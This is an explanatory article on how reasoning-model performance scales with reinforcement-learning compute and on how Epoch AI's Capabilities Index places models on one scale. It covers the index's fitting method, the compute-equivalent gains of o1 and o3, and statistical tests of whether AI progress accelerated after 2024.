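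In May 2025, Josh You expected growth at that pace to end "perhaps within a year", when reinforcement learning would make up most of a training run and could grow no faster than the largest runs, about fourfold a year. Progress in reasoning models might then slow.

His conclusion holds up reasonably well if R1 used less compute than he assumed. The largest training runs at the time used more than 10²⁶ FLOP. If that frontier starts at 10²⁶ FLOP and grows fourfold a year, while reinforcement learning compute grows tenfold every four months, reinforcement learning catches up after 11 months from a starting point of 6 × 10²³ FLOP. It takes about 15 months from 1.2 × 10²³ FLOP, the figure implied by R1-Zero's chip time at V3's rate of computation. The forecast depends little on the starting point because growth is so fast, but it depends heavily on the assumption that developers could sustain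 that growth.

You was less sure that they could. They might run out of varied, difficult problems with checkable answers, and parallel experiments might cost far more than the final training run. He also thought progress might outlast the growth in compute, because better data and algorithms, rather than more computation, may have produced most of the improvement in reasoning models so far.

### A controlled scaling study

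Comparing two OpenAI models can't isolate the effect of compute because they differ in too many other ways. Khatri and colleagues instead tracked the progress of one 8-billion-parameter model over long training runs. They used about 53,000 math problems and held out 1,000 of them for testing. Every 100 training steps, the model attempted each held-out problem 16 times. The longest run took 100,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia GB200s, and the whole study took more than 400,000.

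They fitted the average score R to reinforcement-learning compute C with this curve:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R₀ is the starting score, and A is the ceiling the score approaches with unlimited compute. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half the possible gain, and B sets the steepness of the curve. Plotted against the logarithm of compute, the score follows another S-curve, but it levels off at A instead of 100%.

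For the longest run, they fitted the curve to the data between 1,500 and 50,000 hours, then let training continue. The scores up to 100,000 hours closely followed the prediction. The fit gave B = 1.70 and a ceiling of 64.5%. Fitting a power law, the usual choice for pretraining, to the same data gave a ceiling of 100%, which was plainly wrong. Three repeated runs with a standard setup suggested an error of about 2 points on the ceiling.

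With B = 1.70, the returns shrink quickly:

| Reinforcement-learning compute | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|
| C_mid | 50% |
| 2 × C_mid | 76% |
| 4 × C_mid | 91% |
| 8 × C_mid | 97% |

The first doubling of compute after the midpoint adds 26 percentage points of the possible gain, and the third adds only 6. A developer who kept training the same model in the same way would soon be using much more compute for very little improvement.

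But the ceiling depends on the training method and the model. In one comparison, calculating the model's final layer at higher numerical precision raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%. Allowing longer attempts slowed early learning but led to a higher ceiling, as did larger batches. Model size also mattered a lot, with Meta's larger Llama 4 Scout overtaking the 8-billion-parameter model using a sixth of its reinforcement-learning compute. A company can therefore get further gains after a curve flattens by changing the method or the base model, and o3 may have differed from o1 in both.

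The study is a better guide to later growth than to the initial jump. Khatri and colleagues had fine-tuned the model on chains of thought before reinforcement learning began, so it could already reason at length. The held-out problems also came from the same collection as the training problems. AIME 2024 scores rose along with scores on the held-out problems, but the researchers did not try to measure fully how well the gains carried over to other tests.

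### Why total compute is no longer enough

A fit that uses total training compute treats every FLOP alike. That did little harm while pretraining made up nearly all of the total. To see what changes, suppose that a tenfold increase in either pretraining or reinforcement learning is worth 15 points, roughly as in the two estimates for AIME and MATH:

score = 15 × log₁₀(pretraining) + 15 × log₁₀(reinforcement learning) + constant

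If a model has had 100 units of pretraining compute and 5 of reinforcement learning, another 5 units of pretraining would add 0.3 points to its score, while another 5 of reinforcement learning would double that stage and add 4.5 points. Total compute is 110 units either way, so a fit based on the total would predict the same score in both cases. At the starting point, an extra FLOP of reinforcement learning raises the score 20 times as much as an extra FLOP of pretraining, because the reinforcement learning stage is a twentieth of the size. This advantage disappears when the two stages are equal in size.

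In real models, pretraining and reinforcement learning interact. *IsoCompute Playbook* (2026) finds that the results of reinforcement learning depend on how the base model and the training problems fit together, as well as on total compute. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) varies compute in both stages and fits a scaling law for how pretraining changes the later learning curve. A useful model of how reasoning performance scales with compute would need at least two compute figures, one for each stage.

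The evidence from 2026 does not establish that the early returns have shrunk at the frontier. Returns clearly shrink within a single run, as Khatri and colleagues found in 2025. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* cites other 2025 experiments in which the gains from later training levelled off as compute grew. Newer work is mostly about how to use the compute well. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026), for example, finds that the best model size and training settings follow power laws in compute.

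None of these studies covers a series of leading commercial models with known reinforcement-learning compute. The nearest substitute is an April 2026 report by Denain and Alexander Barry, listed in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. It found strong evidence of faster progress on three of four capability measures and attributed the faster progress to reasoning models. That finding is hard to reconcile with a collapse in returns soon after o3, but it is compatible with a gradual decline, because developers could have kept scores rising by using much more compute for each gain.

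## How a capability index puts both eras on one scale

Comparing progress before and after o1 requires a scale on which both old and new models have informative scores, and no single benchmark provides one. GPT-4o already scored 88% on MMLU, which left o1 little room to improve, while no model before o3 scored more than about 2% on FrontierMath. According to Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI*, models tend to reach a benchmark's ceiling within one to three years.

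A better-designed test would help only a little, as *A benchmark is a sensor* explains using a test of 1,000 questions. If the questions are all about equally hard, the test is precise only for models near that level. If their difficulty varies widely, the test covers more models but gives noisier results, because few questions suit each one.

A capability index uses scores on many benchmarks to estimate how capable each model is and how difficult each benchmark is, which lets researchers compare models that were never tested on the same benchmark. Epoch AI's index, the ECI, uses the approach of *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, by Anson Ho, Jean-Stanislas Denain and three colleagues.

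### Capability, difficulty and slope

The paper uses one equation for every model and benchmark:

score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's slope. The function σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) is the same S-curve as in the compute fits. In log-odds, the equation becomes a straight line:

log-odds of score = α(C − D)

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. The slope determines how fast the score changes around that point, and it is steeper when the benchmark's questions are closer in difficulty.

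Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks that both have a difficulty of 145.4 on the ECI scale. ARC-AGI has a slope of 0.21, so a model needs about 13 more ECI points to raise its score from 20% to 80%. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, has a slope of 0.08, so the same improvement takes about 35 points. ARC-AGI is therefore better at separating models close to its difficulty level, while WeirdML is useful over a wider range.

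The equation contains neither training compute nor release dates, so the fit does not assume that newer or larger models are better.

### How overlapping models link two tests

An invented example has four models and two tests. The easy test has a slope of 1 and a difficulty of 0, which fixes the scale.

| Model | Easy test | Hard test | Estimated capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (oldest) | 27% | – | −1 |
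| 2 | 73% | 5% | 1 |
| 3 | 88% | 27% | 2 |
| 4 (newest) | – | 73% | 3 |

The last column follows from the scores in four steps:

1. On the easy test, a model's log-odds equal its capability. This gives −1, 1 and 2 for the first three models.
2. On the hard test, models 2 and 3 have log-odds of about −3 and −1. One unit of capability is therefore worth 2 in log-odds, so the hard test has a slope of 2.
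3. Model 3 is 1 short of even odds on the hard test, which at that slope is half a unit of capability. The test's difficulty is therefore 2.5.
4. Model 4 has log-odds of 1 on the hard test, which puts it half a unit above that difficulty, at 3.

Model 4 is four units more capable than model 1, although they have no test in common. The result depends heavily on models 2 and 3, which took both tests. If model 2 had scored 2% on the hard test instead of 5%, model 4's capability would be 2.7, and if model 2 had scored 8%, it would be 3.4.

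### Fitting the real scores

The paper's data consist of 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. Epoch AI ran some of the tests itself and collected other results from outside sources. It left out models with scores on three or fewer benchmarks because they would do little to link the tests.

Real scores are never as consistent as the invented ones, so no set of capabilities and difficulties reproduces them all. The paper uses least squares to find the values that minimise the sum of the squared differences between predicted and actual scores, with a small penalty to discourage extreme values. The fit has 253 free parameters, about one for every five scores, and its typical error is around 10 percentage points.

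The scale's unit and zero point are arbitrary. Doubling every capability and difficulty while halving every slope leaves all the predicted scores unchanged, and so does adding the same number to every capability and difficulty. The paper fixes both by giving WinoGrande, an old common-sense test, a slope of 1 and a difficulty of 0. On that scale, GPT-4o has a capability of 1.77 and GPT-5 at high reasoning effort has 2.65.

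The ECI instead uses two models as anchors, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) set at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. These models are 0.84 units apart in the paper, so one of the paper's units equals about 24 ECI points. Because the zero point is arbitrary, only differences between scores are meaningful, and an ECI of 150 does not mean 15% more capability than an ECI of 130.

Epoch AI has changed its statistical method since the paper. According to Epoch AI's *Overview*, the ECI now combines 41 benchmarks and uses a Bayesian fit, which gives a range of plausible values for each capability and difficulty. The new method allows some benchmarks to be noisier than others and assumes less scatter near 0% and 100%, where an error of a few points corresponds to a large difference in capability. A model must have at least four scores between 10% and 90% after adjustments such as correcting for guessing.

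Both versions differ from standard item response theory, which test designers developed for exams. That method uses each person's right and wrong answers to individual questions, while Epoch AI uses a model's average score on a whole benchmark. Many benchmarks have no question-level results available, so using averages lets the index cover a much wider range of difficulty. The disadvantage is that MMLU, with about 16,000 questions, contributes one score per model, the same as GPQA Diamond with 198. Splitting a benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its influence without adding information.

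### Readings for o1, o3 and their predecessors

These are the readings in Epoch AI's data of 1 September 2026:

| Model | Release | ECI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | 120.8 to 130.1 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 128.8 | 124.2 to 130.7 |
| o1-preview | September 2024 | 135.8 | 132.2 to 139.3 |
| o1-mini | September 2024 | 136.6 | 133.0 to 138.0 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 140.9 to 143.7 |
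| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 133.1 | 128.6 to 135.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 139.7 | 137.3 to 140.8 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 137.6 | 134.9 to 139.4 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 147.1 | 145.3 to 148.5 |

The anchors have no intervals because they define the scale. Every other interval describes uncertainty about a model's position relative to them.

o1 is 13.9 points above GPT-4o, and o3 is another 4.4 points above o1. The intervals for the three models do not overlap. About half of the rise from GPT-4o to o1 had already come with o1-preview. GPT-4.5, with its much larger pretraining run, is 8.8 points above GPT-4o and falls between o1-preview and o1.

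The contrast with earlier progress is less certain than the jump itself, because it depends on which version of GPT-4 is the baseline. GPT-4o scores 2.6 points above the March 2023 version, released 14 months earlier. The June 2023 version has an ECI of 121.9, which puts GPT-4o 6.9 points above it after 11 months. The two GPT-4 versions probably differed much less than the gap of more than four points between them suggests, and their intervals overlap widely.

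The index readings, together with the published slope and difficulty of ARC-AGI, imply ARC-AGI scores of about 3% for GPT-4o, 36% for o1 and 59% for o3. ARC Prize measured 5% for GPT-4o, up to 32% for o1 and 53% for the released o3. The match is reasonable, but some agreement is expected because the index is partly based on ARC-AGI scores.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* also compares the index with time horizons. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, defines a model's time horizon as the time a skilled human needs for tasks that the model completes with 50% success. The paper finds that capability predicts the logarithm of the time horizon fairly well (R² of 0.85). By its formula, the 0.51-unit gain from GPT-4o to o1 should multiply the time horizon by 6.6. METR's measurements, as listed by Epoch AI, show an increase by a factor of 4.3, from 9 minutes for GPT-4o to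 39 minutes for o1 at medium effort.

### Index gains as training compute

The paper relates capability to training compute F with a second equation:

C = k ln F + b

Here k is the return on compute, and b is the quality of the algorithms and data. To estimate k, the paper compares models within three of Meta's families, each trained with one set of methods. The estimates are 0.18 for LLaMA, 0.20 for LLaMA 2 and 0.12 for LLaMA 3.1, and they average 0.168. At that average, a tenfold increase in compute adds 0.39 units, or about 9 ECI points.

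If b stays the same, a gain in capability corresponds to this increase in compute:

compute factor = e^(gain / k)

The gain from GPT-4o to o1 is 2.28 − 1.77 = 0.51. Dividing by 0.168 gives 3.04, and e^3.04 is about 21. A non-reasoning model would therefore have needed roughly 21 times GPT-4o's training compute to match o1 on this index.

The factors below are calculated from published scores and the paper's values of k, and are not the paper's own estimates. DeepSeek's gain of 6.6 ECI points converts to 0.28 units on the paper's scale.

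| Comparison | Gain in capability | Factor at k = 0.168 | Factor for k from 0.20 to 0.12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o to GPT-4.5 | 0.32 | 7 | 5 to 14 |
| GPT-4o to o1 (high effort) | 0.51 | 21 | 13 to 70 |
| GPT-4o to o3 (high effort) | 0.74 | 82 | 40 to 480 |
| DeepSeek-V3 to R1 | 0.28 | 5 | 4 to 10 |

All four factors include ordinary algorithmic progress between the releases, as well as any actual increase in training compute. The paper estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls about sixfold a year. At that rate, algorithmic progress would account for a factor of 2.8 over the seven months from GPT-4o to o1. Dividing 21 by 2.8 would leave a factor of about 7 for everything else. Over the 11 months from GPT-4o to o3, algorithmic progress would account for a factor of 5.2, and dividing 82 by 5.2 would leave about 16.

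Those adjustments may remove too much, because the sixfold rate comes from frontier models that include reasoning models and so already includes part of the effect of reasoning training. The rate is also very uncertain, with estimates ranging from a factor of 1 to 50 per year.

The DeepSeek comparison avoids most of this problem because V3 and R1 share a base model and came out less than a month apart. Its factor of 5 is probably too low, since V3 had already learned from an earlier version of R1. Even so, it is better evidence that reasoning training caused the gain than the larger factors for o1 and o3 are.

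Like the compute-equivalent gains on single benchmarks, the factors for o1 and o3 include the effect of longer thinking as if it came from training. The index doesn't measure price or speed, so two models that get the same answers have the same ECI even if one needs ten times as many tokens.

Small changes in the index have large effects on these results. At the average k, an increase of 2.8 ECI points doubles the equivalent compute. The September 2026 readings for GPT-4o and o1 each differ from the paper's scores by less than two ECI points, but using them raises the factor from 21 to 32. The result of 21 is therefore compatible with Ho and Berg's estimate of 9 for o1 on GPQA Diamond.

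### One number for many skills

The equation assumes that a single ability determines all of a model's scores. This is a useful approximation because models that rank high on one benchmark tend to rank high on others. Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* compares how 17 benchmarks rank models and finds a median correlation of 0.73. The figure is 0.79 for pairs in the same category and still 0.68 for pairs in different categories.

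Such correlations partly reflect the passage of time. A model from 2025 usually beats one from 2023 at everything because it was trained with more compute, better data and better methods. Scores on different benchmarks would rise together even if each improvement helped with different skills, so high correlations across several years are weak evidence that reasoning training in particular raised one general ability.

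A stricter test is to examine the residuals, the differences between actual scores and the equation's predictions. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* reports an average R² of 0.71 for benchmarks with more than 25 scores and 0.81 for those with more than 40. The remaining errors follow a pattern. Claude models score higher than predicted on SWE-bench Verified but lower on GeoBench, a test of geography from images, where Gemini models score higher than predicted.

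In a 2025 analysis for Epoch AI, Greg Burnham found the same pattern in nearly the same data. Two components explained most of the variation in his principal component analysis. The first corresponds roughly to general capability. He called the second "Claudiness", a combination of strong coding with weak vision and mathematics.

*A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) gives each model four scores, for fluid intelligence, scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities, and older question-answering tests. Its results are not fully stable, since four of its ten runs reached a somewhat different solution for the human groups it compares with the models. Splitting the scores this way is plausible for o1, which improved greatly on AIME but hardly at all on MMLU. A single score averages over such differences, so the size of o1's jump depends on how many benchmarks of each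 kind the index contains.

o1-mini may be an example. It was weak on general facts, yet its ECI is slightly above o1-preview's. The gap of 0.9 points is much smaller than the uncertainty, but an index that gave more weight to factual knowledge would probably reverse the order.

Separate indices for each subject cannot settle the question yet. Epoch AI publishes indices for mathematics and software engineering, but these use benchmark difficulties and slopes from the general index. *Domain-specific ECI* warns that they are unsuitable for comparing long-term progress between subjects.

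### Which benchmarks enter, and how much they count

Epoch AI looks for benchmarks that are diverse, economically valuable, widely used and not yet saturated. A benchmark has more influence on the index if many models have scores on it and those scores separate the models clearly, and almost none if every model scores 99%. Epoch AI does not set these weights by hand. Its *FAQ* adds that harder benchmarks reveal more about general capability.

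These rules could favour reasoning models. Seventeen of the benchmarks listed in the paper came out after o1-preview, and their designers knew what the latest models could do. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, an essay on measuring AI progress, points out that many of the new tests cover mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning. If hard benchmarks mostly test what reasoning models are good at, those models will get higher capability scores than they would on a more balanced set.

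The essay's point is hard to dismiss because the paper's main check of benchmark choice does not address it. The check repeats the fit 100 times, removing benchmarks at random each time. The median rate of progress is 0.54 units a year, almost the same as the original 0.55, with a 95% range of 0.43 to 0.64, so the conclusions do not depend on any one benchmark. But every random selection comes from the same collection, so a bias shared by most of the new benchmarks would remain.

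A second check looks for signs that developers optimise for particular tests or report scores selectively. It compares benchmarks from 2024 onwards that at least one leading company had publicly reported with those that none had. Models' capabilities came out 0.12 units higher on the reported set. Random divisions of the benchmarks often produced differences that large, with p-values between 0.10 and 0.37, so the gap could be due to chance.

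Even if the gap were real, it would explain less than a quarter of o1's lead over GPT-4o. It would matter more when converted to compute, because 0.12 units is equivalent to doubling training compute. The check also averages over all models, so it could miss a larger effect on reasoning models alone.

Selective reporting is a smaller concern because Epoch AI includes results from its own tests and from independent leaderboards, and it publishes them whether or not they are favorable to the developer.

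### New tests and the shape of the curve

Difficulty estimates are least reliable for the newest benchmarks. When even the best models score near zero, all the data lie on the flat part of the S-curve, and very different difficulties fit them almost equally well. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* says its difficulty estimates for such tests are probably somewhat too high. The index would then overstate the capability of the first models to do well on them, as it did for model 4 in the invented example when model 2 scored 8%.

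This affects the latest models more than o1 or o3, because many later models have now been scored on the tests that were new in 2024 and 2025. An earlier edition of the ECI, with data up to December 2025, put GPT-4o at 128.3, o1 at 142.3 and o3 at 146.8. All three values rose by less than half a point by September 2026, so the gap between GPT-4o and o1 barely changed. The lower end of GPT-4o's interval rose from 117.9 to 124.2. The two editions share many scores and both anchors, so their agreement does not rule out a lasting bias.

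The shape of the curve is a more basic assumption, and it determines how much capability a given rise in score represents. On a benchmark with a slope of 1, the logistic curve makes a rise from 27% to 50% worth one unit of capability and a rise from 27% to 88% worth three. Epoch AI describes the ECI as linear, meaning that a 10-point gain should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on the scale. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* objects that the data establish the order of the models much better than the distances between them.

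The paper's results support this objection. A straight line that stops at 0% and 100% fitted slightly better than the S-curve, with an R² of 0.868 against 0.864, and the two performed similarly in cross-validation, which tests predictions on scores left out of the fit. Benchmark scores alone therefore cannot determine which curve is right.

The broad picture depends less on the choice of curve. According to the essay, models' ECI has a correlation of about 0.97 with their simple rank order. The gap between GPT-4o and o1 would probably be large under any reasonable curve, but the compute factors could change a lot because they grow exponentially with the gap.

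### The return on compute at larger scale

The value of k is also uncertain, because two of the three model families used to estimate it were trained with much less compute than GPT-4o. The largest LLaMA 2 model took roughly 8 × 10²³ FLOP, about 1/45 of the compute estimated for GPT-4o. Only LLaMA 3.1 reaches GPT-4o's scale. Its k of 0.12 is the lowest of the three and gives the highest factor for o1, 70.

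The paper describes the LLaMA 3.1 result as suspicious because it implies that algorithms improved about twentyfold a year, well above earlier central estimates. The analysis still includes the family because there was no strong reason to exclude it. Adding Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 family, which the main analysis omits because its models are distilled, gives another k of 0.15 and a factor of 30.

The September 2026 readings also suggest that returns on compute may shrink as models grow. From the 8-billion to the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, the ECI rises by 10.1 points for about 11 times the compute, or 9.7 points per tenfold increase. From the 70-billion to the 405-billion version, it rises by 3.5 points for 4.8 times the compute, or 5.1 points per tenfold increase. The intervals for the two larger models overlap, so the apparent decline in returns could be noise. If it is real,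 a non-reasoning model would have needed far more than 21 times GPT-4o's compute to match o1.

Fitting one line through all models with compute estimates gives a higher k, 0.22, and reduces the factor for o1 to 10. According to the paper, this k is too high because newer models tend to have both more compute and better methods, so a pooled fit attributes some of the improvement from methods to compute. This bias is the opposite of the one in Denain's pooled GPQA data.

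GPT-4.5 again provides a check at the right scale, because it gained 0.32 units over GPT-4o with an estimated 3.2 to 15 times as much compute. If compute explains the whole gain, k is between 0.12 and 0.28, and o1's gain is equivalent to using 6 to 75 times GPT-4o's compute. If better methods explain part of GPT-4.5's gain, k is lower and the multiple for o1 is higher. The average k of 0.168 is plausible for models of this size, but an error of a factor of three in either direction in o1's multiple would not be surprising.

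The conversion also assumes that better methods raise b and leave k unchanged. If reasoning training helps large models more than small ones, it also changes k, and no single compute factor describes the improvement. The paper's data included too few models at very different levels of compute to test this.

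## Statistical tests for faster progress since 2024

With models from both eras on one scale, researchers can plot the best score to date over time and test whether it has risen faster since 2024. A trend line with a bend always fits past scores at least as well as a straight line, so each test needs a safeguard against mistaking noise for a bend. Epoch AI's researchers have published four such analyses, with different safeguards. All four found faster progress after the spring or autumn of 2024, but they share many of the same benchmark scores, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among four independent studies would be.

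### A speed-up just under the threshold

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* first fits a single line to the frontier models, those that beat every earlier model when they came out. This line rises by 0.55 capability units a year, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 0.67. The paper then fits two lines that meet at a breakpoint, whose date is estimated from the data. The slope is 0.352 units a year up to April 2024 and 0.689 afterwards, or about 8 and 16 points a year on the ECI scale. The second slope is 1.95 times the first, just short of the factor of 2 that the paper requires an acceleration to exceed before counting it as detected.

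The paper tests the method on simulated histories in which benchmarks get harder at a steady rate while models improve at a rate that suddenly rises in a known year. The method is given only the resulting benchmark scores. With moderate noise, it detected a doubling of the pace within two to three months if all models sped up. Noise mattered most, and raising it from half the baseline level to four times that level made detection take 4.1 times as long on average.

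The same method also falsely detected an acceleration in an average of 38% of simulated histories with a constant pace. The rate ranged from 14% to 54%, depending on the noise and the length of the period. A high rate is expected because the method searches for the date at which a bend fits the scores best, and a few scores that are high or low by chance can produce a bend.

If the method always detected a real acceleration and raised a false alarm 38% of the time, a positive result would multiply the odds of a real acceleration by 1 / 0.38, or 2.6. That would raise a 50% probability to 72%. The historical result of 1.95 fell below the threshold of 2 and so did not count as positive, although such a small difference means little when the threshold is a matter of choice. The paper recommends using the method to flag possible accelerations for further study.

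A forecasting exercise also suggests faster progress. A line fitted to the frontier as of the start of September 2024 slightly underestimated the following year's scores, and all the models that advanced the frontier after October 2024 were reasoning models. The paper states that the starting date was deliberately chosen as the least favourable for the forecast.

### Two lines through 17 frontier models

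Epoch AI repeated the two-line fit on the ECI itself, with 149 models from December 2021 to December 2025. Only 17 of them were frontier models. The fitted curve was

ECI = a + b × t + c × max(0, t − τ)

where t is the date and τ is the breakpoint. Before τ the last term is zero and the slope is b. After τ the slope is b + c. A computer tried 5,000 dates for τ, fitted the curve for each and kept the date with the smallest sum of squared errors, which was 8 April 2024. The ECI frontier rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and by 15.5 afterwards, 1.85 times as fast.

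To check whether the bend was worth the added complexity, Epoch AI compared this curve with a single line on two standard criteria:

AIC = n × ln(RSS / n) + 2k

BIC = n × ln(RSS / n) + k × ln(n)

RSS is the sum of squared errors, n is the number of points and k is the number of adjustable values in the fit. A lower result is better. The first term falls as the fit improves, and the second penalises complexity. With 17 points, ln(n) is 2.8, so the BIC penalises each adjustable value more heavily than the AIC does.

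| Model | Adjustable values | R² | AIC | BIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One line | 2 | 0.94 | 48.8 | 50.4 |
| Two joined lines | 4 | 0.97 | 43.6 | 47.0 |

A single line already accounts for 94% of the variation (R² recalculated from the published scores), and adding the bend removes about two-fifths of the remaining squared error. The AIC difference of 5.2 corresponds to a ratio of e^(5.2/2), or 13.5 to 1, in favour of two lines. The BIC gives 5.7 to 1. Both ratios are probably too high, because the criteria count the breakpoint as one ordinary parameter, but searching 5,000 dates for it makes a good fit by chance more likely.

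The bootstrap measures how much the result depends on particular models. It draws random samples from the original data with replacement, so that some models appear several times and others not at all, and repeats the analysis on each sample. In 2,000 resampled sets of frontier points, two lines beat one on the AIC 90% of the time and on the BIC about 80% of the time. Epoch AI also resampled the full dataset and found new frontier models each time, which gave these intervals:

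| Quantity | Best fit | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Slope before the breakpoint | 8.3 points a year | 6 to 11 |
| Slope after the breakpoint | 15.5 points a year | 13 to 18 |
| Speed-up | 1.85 times | 1.3 to 3.1 |
| Breakpoint | 8 April 2024 | 17 March 2023 to 19 August 2024 |

The interval for the speed-up excludes 1, which is better evidence than the *Rosetta Stone* paper's threshold test, but it ranges from a modest increase to a tripling. The date of the breakpoint is also uncertain by well over a year. Bootstrapping cannot correct errors in the original scores because it only resamples them.

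The slope before the breakpoint depends on just six models, four of them from the 14 weeks between December 2021 and March 2022. Over those weeks the frontier rose from 104.0 to 118.6. It then took until April 2024 to reach 127.3. The slope of 8.3 points a year therefore averages a sudden rise and two years of slow growth. The early scores are also very uncertain, with a range of 104 to 122 for GPT-3.5. Epoch AI reports that leaving out pre-2023 models does not substantially change its conclusions.

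One of the 17 points appears to have the wrong date. The table lists Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro at 132.3 on 24 May 2024, but Epoch AI's September 2026 data give 127.2 for the May version and 132.7 for a version released in September 2024. With the later date, the model would never have been at the frontier, because o1-mini had already scored higher. Claude 3.5 Sonnet would take its place. Refitting the curve gives slopes of about 8.2 points a year before a breakpoint in early May 2024 and about 16.2 after it. The error slightly weakened the case for a speed-up.

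The result for time horizons was similar but smaller, with a 40% acceleration in October 2024. Epoch AI acknowledged that neither analysis compared the bend with a smooth curve that gets steadily steeper. If progress had been accelerating gradually all along, two joined lines would also fit the data better than one, and the best breakpoint would be wherever the lines most closely approximated the curve.

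### Predicting scores six months ahead

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fills this gap by comparing eight curves, several of which accelerate smoothly. It applies them to four measures:

- the ECI, extended back to March 2022 with a score for GPT-3.5
- the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon
- a mathematics index based on MATH Level 5, FrontierMath, OTIS Mock AIME and results from the MathArena site
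- an index based on the machine-learning tasks of WeirdML V2.

The mathematics and WeirdML indices use results on individual questions or attempts, as standard item response theory does.

| Curve | Formula | Pace of progress |
|---|---|---|
| Global line | a + bt | Constant |
| Reasoning split | A separate line for each kind of model | Can jump and change with reasoning models |
| Piecewise line | One line, or two with a breakpoint | Changes at one date if the BIC favours it |
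| Log-augmented line | a + t(b + c ln t) | Rises slowly |
| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | Rises by the same amount each year |
| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p above 1 | Rises at a rate set by p |
| Exponential | a + b × e^(ct) | Rises by the same percentage each year |
| Hyperbolic | a + b / (t₀ − t) | Becomes infinite on date t₀ |

Each curve was tested on scores that had not been used to fit it. For the ECI, Epoch AI fitted the curves to data up to June 2024 and measured how far their predictions were from the later scores. It then added the next model to the data, refitted the curves and repeated the test until no models were left. This guards against overfitting because a curve that fits noise in old scores will usually predict new ones badly. The main measure was the root-mean-square error over the following six months, a period chosen in advance.

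On the ECI, time horizons and mathematics, separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models gave the best predictions. The line for reasoning models started higher and rose roughly two to three times as fast. The three results partly overlap because FrontierMath counts towards both the ECI and the mathematics index.

More frequent releases could make progress look faster than it was. If developers' best internal models improved by a steady 10 points a year, the best public model would trail the best internal one by an average of 5 points with yearly releases and 0.4 points with monthly releases. Switching from yearly to monthly releases would raise the average public score by 4.6 points and make the trend look steeper for a while, even if research did not speed up.

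Epoch AI prepared the data in four ways to check for this. The standard way used models that set a record at release. The second used only the main numbered models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which removes many minor updates. The third assigned a score to every day by carrying the latest record forward. The fourth drew a straight line from each record to the next, which in the example above would recover the true 10 points a year at either release rate. For the first two, Epoch AI averaged prediction errors over days as well as over releases, so that months with many releases did not get extra weight. The main conclusions held in every case.

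The test gave less clear results about the shape of the acceleration. Epoch AI dropped individual models, or a tenth of the daily data at a time, and counted a curve among the best if it fit better than the best overall curve in at least 5% of these trials. Several faster-than-linear curves also performed well on each measure. Epoch AI describes the procedure as approximate, without the guarantees of a formal statistical test.

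A few years of data cannot show whether progress sped up suddenly or accelerated all along. For example, a score that starts at zero and rises by 8 points a year for two years, then by 15 points a year, stays within 1.5 points of the steadily accelerating quadratic 6t + 1.375t² over the first four years.

| Years | Two joined lines | Quadratic |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 7.4 |
| 2 | 16 | 17.5 |
| 3 | 31 | 30.4 |
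| 4 | 46 | 46 |
| 6 | 76 | 85.5 |

Over the first four years, the curves never differ by more than 1.5 points, which is less than the uncertainty of most ECI scores. Two years later, they are almost 10 points apart. Both curves show faster progress, but they lead to very different forecasts, and a test with a six-month horizon has little power to distinguish them.

WeirdML V2 was the exception, showing no sign of acceleration, and a single straight line predicted its scores best. Epoch AI suggests that developers have not focused their reinforcement learning on conditions like this benchmark's, where a model gets only five attempts to submit working code and cannot use external tools. The test could also have missed a real change, because the data include only about a year of scores from before reasoning models.

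The three measures that accelerated are weighted towards programming and mathematics, which suit reinforcement learning because their answers can be checked. The WeirdML result is too weak to show that progress in other areas stayed at its old pace, but it is a reason not to assume the same two- to threefold speed-up on work that is hard to grade.

### Separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models

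In September 2026, Epoch AI applied the winning description to newer data, fitting separate lines to reasoning and non-reasoning models. The reasoning line covers the 13 models that set a record among reasoning models, from o1-mini in September 2024 to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. The non-reasoning line covers ten record-setters, from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5. The reasoning line rises by 14 points a year and the non-reasoning line by 6.

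Unlike the two-segment fit, this one does not force the lines to meet, so it also estimates the jump in level. On 12 September 2024, when OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini, the reasoning line was at 137.3 and the non-reasoning line at 132.6. The jump of 4.7 points equals about nine months of progress at the old rate, or four months at the new one.

The first reasoning models were not far enough above the trend line for non-reasoning models to stand out individually. The table compares them with that line on their release dates. The line's 90% prediction interval is the range that should contain the next record-setting non-reasoning model nine times out of ten. It accounts for both uncertainty about the line and the usual scatter of models around it.

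| Model | Date used by Epoch AI | ECI | Non-reasoning line | 90% prediction interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 12 September 2024 | 135.8 | 132.6 | 127.3 to 137.7 |
| o1-mini | 12 September 2024 | 136.6 | 132.6 | 127.3 to 137.7 |
| o1 | 17 December 2024 | 142.7 | 134.3 | 129.0 to 139.2 |

From index scores alone, an observer in September 2024 could not have ruled out that the old trend still held and had produced an unusually good model. o1 scored 3.5 points above the top of the range, which made that explanation unlikely.

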